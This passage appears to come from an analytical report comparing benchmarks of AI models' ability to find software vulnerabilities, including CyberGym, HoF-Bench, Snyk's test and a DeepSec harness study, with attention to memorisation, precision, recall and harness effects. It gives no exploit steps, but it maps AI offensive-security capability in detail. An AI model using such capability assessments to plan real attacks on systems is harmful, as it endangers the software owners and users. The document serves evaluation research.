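Memorisation is harder to rule out, because CyberGym's flaws and their fixes became public between January 2017 and April 2025, and a model's training data could include them. In 2025, Wang and colleagues compared success rates on flaws from before and after each model's knowledge cutoff, the date its training data ends. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved 11.9% of the earlier flaws and 12.1% of the later ones. GPT-4.1's rate fell from 9.7% to 5.6%.

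They saw no strong evidence of memorisation in this. But only 139 of the 1,507 flaws date from after July 2024, so the later groups were probably small, and GPT-4.1's drop could be chance or a real effect. The check would be hard to repeat on current models, because their training data presumably runs past April 2025 and the test has no flaws from after that.

The scores are also close to their ceiling. AESIR failed fewer than 50 tasks, and some of those may be impossible or badly specified. People checked 300 of the descriptions and judged 96% of them adequate, which suggests that about 60 of the 1,507 tasks have inadequate ones. The systems in fourth to sixth place in August scored 91.0%, 90.9% and 90.8%, a difference of about three tasks between fourth and sixth. This problem isn't limited to CyberGym. In *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing the tests*, Constantin (2026) reported in July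 that models were improving faster than anyone could build tests for them.

The Berkeley group has added harder tests, including ExploitGym and CyberGym-E2E, which covers the whole process from discovery to patching, according to Berkeley RDI's *Agentic AI Weekly* (2026). Other organisations keep their tasks private so that models can't train on them:

- Vals AI's *CyberBench* (2026) tests whether agents can find and patch flaws. On November 5, a model called Wonder led with 80.4%, ahead of GPT-6 Sol with 78.0% and Gemini 4 Argon with 77.9%.
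- BB Arena's *Which AI models can find and prove real vulnerabilities?* (2026) uses 100 private web and API targets and gives agents no source code or hints. On November 25, the best model, Claude Opus 5, had solved 22.

The low scores on BB Arena's test show that a model can do very well at crashing C programs from a description and still fail most attacks on an unfamiliar website. They aren't evidence that models memorised CyberGym, because the tasks are very different and BB Arena counts a target as solved only if the agent completes all four steps of an attack.

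### AISLE's test of small models

When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026, it showcased several old flaws the model had found. In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, Fort tested whether small, cheap models could find the same flaws. For the FreeBSD flaw CVE-2026-4747, he gave eight models the vulnerable function and told them it handled login data from the network, including a length supplied by the sender. All eight found the flaw. The smallest had 3.6 billion active parameters and cost $0.11 per million tokens.

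The 27-year-old OpenBSD flaw was harder, and only GPT-OSS-120b identified the full chain of errors. Qwen3 32B, which had correctly rated the FreeBSD flaw as critical, labeled the OpenBSD code robust. Fort concluded that no single model is best at security work and that a company's advantage comes from its system rather than its model.

Critics objected that Fort had done the hardest part for the models. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?* points out that the models received the relevant code and hints about what to look for. A commenter on *Small models also found the vulnerabilities that Mythos found* compared this to looking for a needle among two pieces of straw instead of in a haystack. Fort had written in his post that the tests didn't involve searching a whole codebase, so the dispute is mostly about how much the results imply.

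Fort's follow-up test supports the critics. He ran six models on the FreeBSD function before and after the fix, three times on each version. They found the flaw in all 18 runs on the vulnerable version, but also reported a flaw in 12 of the 18 runs on the fixed version. A recently fixed function is an unusually hard case because it still looks a lot like the vulnerable one. But even if the models wrongly flagged ordinary code only a tenth as often, they would still report about 67 false alarms alongside the real flaw in a codebase with 1,000 safe functions and one flawed one.

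Fort answers that a good system filters out false alarms. In AISLE's *System Over Model*, six models received the whole 1,653-line file, and the harness added five rounds of checking and a final decision by an arbiter. AISLE concludes that even a tiny model would have spotted the flaw, and that nobody needs to choose the right file because its system scans every file in parallel. This weakens the objection about isolating the function. But a test on one file doesn't show how many false alarms would remain after checking the rest of FreeBSD.

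In the discussion under *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?*, Fort also cited AISLE's live findings in curl, FreeBSD and OpenSSL. These findings don't show what small models can do, because AISLE hasn't said which models it used.

### HoF-Bench and a rival test from Snyk

AISLE's larger test, *HoF-Bench*, uses 95 CVE records from eight open-source projects, all of which AISLE attributes to its own system. Simecek, Babayeva and colleagues (2026) ran ten inexpensive models four times each in a simple harness. Each model could search the whole project, but the harness specified one to seven files to analyse, always including the vulnerable one. A more powerful model graded the reports. It wasn't shown which system had written them, and it gave credit only if a report correctly identified the code path, cause, attack condition and impact.

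The best model, GPT-5.6 Luna, found 65 of the 95 flaws (68%) over its four runs. On average, a single run found about 68% of the flaws that a model found in all four. Results varied widely by language, with best scores of 24 out of 24 for JavaScript, 19 out of 26 for PHP and 28 out of 45 for C.

These figures measure recall when the system is told where to look. Nobody checked whether the other reports described real flaws, so the test can't measure precision. Reviewers would have had to read three or four distinct reports for each listed flaw that a model found.

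In *Attackers Are Using AI to Find Vulnerabilities in Your Code*, written for AISLE, Vlcek compares GPT-5.6 Luna's 68% with 12.1% for Snyk Code, the best conventional scanner on the same test. Conventional scanners apply fixed rules and give the same result each time, so running them four times wouldn't help. In one run, GPT-5.6 Luna would have found roughly 45 to 53 flaws, still about four times Snyk Code's share.

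The choice of flaws is a bigger problem. AISLE's AI found all 95, so the test contains only flaws that at least one AI system can find. The projects had also been through years of conventional scanning, and developers had presumably fixed most of what the scanners reported. Conventional scanners would do badly on the remaining flaws even if they had found hundreds of others in the same code. HoF-Bench is reasonable for comparing AI models, but a poor way to decide whether AI should replace conventional scanners. It also can't rank AISLE's own system, which found every flaw on the list.

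Snyk Code came first in a test that Snyk itself published. *How Deterministic SAST and AI Security Agents Divide the Work* (Tal, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used 108 flaws in 20 web applications. Some were already in deliberately vulnerable demonstration programs, and Snyk's researchers planted others with AI assistance.

| | AISLE's test | Snyk's test |
|---|---|---|
| Snyk Code | 12.1% | 82.4% |
| Best AI scanner in the test | 68% (GPT-5.6 Luna) | 79.3% (Claude Code with Opus 5) |

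Snyk Code's recall is nearly seven times as high on Snyk's test as on AISLE's. The types of flaws tested could explain this gap without either company having cheated. Each flaw in Snyk's test is a path from an attacker's input to a dangerous operation, and conventional scanners are designed to trace such paths.

Snyk Code's lead over Claude Code is also small enough to be due to chance. Snyk Code found 16 flaws that Claude Code missed, and missed 12 that Claude Code found. Two equally good systems would split those 28 flaws at least that unevenly about 57% of the time. Together they found 101 of the 108 flaws, so a company could gain more from using both than from choosing the one with the higher score.

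Snyk's test also shows a harness limiting its model. Claude Code's built-in security review excludes one type of flaw and reports two others only when confidence is extremely high. Opus 5 found nine of the 20 flaws of these types with the built-in review and 16 with a general audit prompt.

### One scanner with 24 models

*How Much Does the Harness Matter, and for Whom?* (Galea Curmi and Wilde, 2026) avoids several of these problems. Galea Curmi and Wilde used DeepSec, an open-source vulnerability scanner from Vercel Labs, to test 24 configurations, each pairing a model with the agent software that runs it. The target was about 150 files of a real program whose flaws weren't yet public, so no model could have memorised a published list of them.

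Each configuration went through the same steps twice. DeepSec used simple pattern matching to pick suspicious files, and the model investigated them, then rechecked its own reports in a new session. The researchers merged duplicates among the reports that passed this check, had a model from a different family review the code, and tried to confirm each flaw with a working demonstration.

The table gives averages over the two runs for some configurations. "Confirmed share" is the precision of the reports the model kept after rechecking them.

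| Model | Confirmed security flaws | Confirmed share | Cost per confirmed flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 121.0 | 85.0% | $0.87 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 105.5 | 89.4% | $0.11 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 95.0 | 94.1% | $0.87 |
| GPT-5.5 | 86.5 | 93.5% | $1.25 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 76.5 | 84.2% | $1.34 |
| MiniMax-M3 | 69.5 | 65.5% | $0.28 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, older version | 69.0 | 73.7% | $1.03 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, newer version | 50.0 | 94.5% | $0.50 |

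The newer DeepSeek V4 Pro had the highest precision of all 24 configurations, at 94.5%, but ranked 19th for the number of flaws found. Its lead in precision is tiny. About six of its 106 reports were rejected, which gives a 95% interval of roughly 88% to 97%, and the precision of GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5 falls within that range. DeepSeek's figure isn't comparable to the 94.2% of reviewed findings that outside firms confirmed for Anthropic, because DeepSeek had already discarded its own doubtful reports and no maintainer judged the rest.

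The study also gives a rough measure of recall. Together, the 24 configurations found 265 distinct security flaws, of which 38 were each found by only one configuration. The best configuration, GLM-5.3, found 160 (60.4%) over two runs. Its true recall must be lower, because the 265 exclude the flaws that all 24 missed.

The GPT models ran in OpenAI's Codex software, the Claude models in Anthropic's software, and most of the others in a minimal open-source agent, so these results don't isolate differences between the models. Galea Curmi and Wilde therefore ran a more controlled experiment with four models, varying only the prompt and the information about the code. The "code map" below lists which functions call each other and where an attacker's data can enter.

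| Confirmed security flaws per run | Minimal prompt | Full DeepSec prompt | Full prompt and code map |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 80.0 | 86.5 | 80.0 |
| Composer-2.5 | 72.5 | 91.5 | 87.0 |
| GLM-5.1 | 30.5 | 71.5 | 42.0 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 13.0 | 21.0 | 25.5 |

The full prompt more than doubled GLM-5.1's findings but raised GPT-5.5's by only 8%. Adding the code map helped only Gemma. Each cell had two runs, and results differed widely between runs, so the exact numbers are unreliable, but the contrast between GLM-5.1 and GPT-5.5 is probably real.

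This makes it hard to compare specialised tools with frontier models, because a harness doesn't add a fixed amount that an evaluator could subtract to measure the model alone. A vendor that shows a large gain from its harness on a cheap model hasn't shown that the harness would improve Mythos. A laboratory that tests its model with a short prompt may get close to that model's best result, but the same test would badly underestimate a weaker model. Evaluators should therefore report each combination of model and harness separately.

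The experiment is too narrow to show that specialised tools will lose their advantage as models improve. It varied only the prompt and the background information, and DeepSec's instructions forbid the model to run the code it is analysing. AESIR, which can run programs and use several models, still beat the strongest frontier models on CyberGym, even allowing for its extra help.

### Do test scores predict live findings?

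CyberGym provides some direct evidence, because agents also found new flaws while taking the test. Some of their inputs crashed the fixed versions of programs, and ten of the flaws behind these crashes turned out to be zero-days in the latest versions. The researchers then ran GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 on the current code of 431 projects, with no descriptions. On the project's website, Wang and colleagues report these results:

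| Model | Crashes | New zero-days | CyberGym score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 16 | 7 | 9.4% |
| GPT-5 | 56 | 22 | 22.0% |

CyberGym reports that scores on its benchmark correlate strongly with the ability to find real vulnerabilities. GPT-5, which scored higher than GPT-4.1, found about three times as many in the same projects with the same harness, and a gap that large is unlikely to be due to chance. But any two points lie on a straight line, so comparing two models can't show how strong the correlation is. GPT-5's higher score also depends on letting it reason at length before acting. Without that, it scored 7.7%, below GPT-4.1.

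Both parts of this comparison also rely on crashes, so a high score could be a good predictor of how well a system finds new memory errors in C libraries but a poor predictor of how well it finds authorization flaws in web applications.

The DeepSec study allows another rough check, on a web program written in TypeScript. GLM-5.1 scored 68.7% on CyberGym, 84% of GPT-5.5's score. In DeepSec, it found 83% as many security flaws as GPT-5.5 with the full prompt but only 38% as many with the minimal prompt, so the close match between 84% and 83% is probably a coincidence. Even if CyberGym measures something that carries over to other software, a change of harness can hide it.

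Galea Curmi and Wilde also tested their four models on 21 CyberGym flaws, giving them the vulnerable file but not the description. GPT-5.5 found 14 in the basic harness and Composer-2.5 found 17. This is too small a sample to show that Composer is better, but the model that does best with a description may not do best without one.

For specialised tools, there is hardly any evidence that test scores predict live findings. AISLE, the leader in public CVE records, isn't among the eight systems in TrendAI's list of CyberGym scores, and TrendAI's announcement doesn't include a count of new flaws that AESIR has found. Checking this properly would require perhaps a dozen systems with both a test score and a count of confirmed live findings, all from the same projects and with the same budget.
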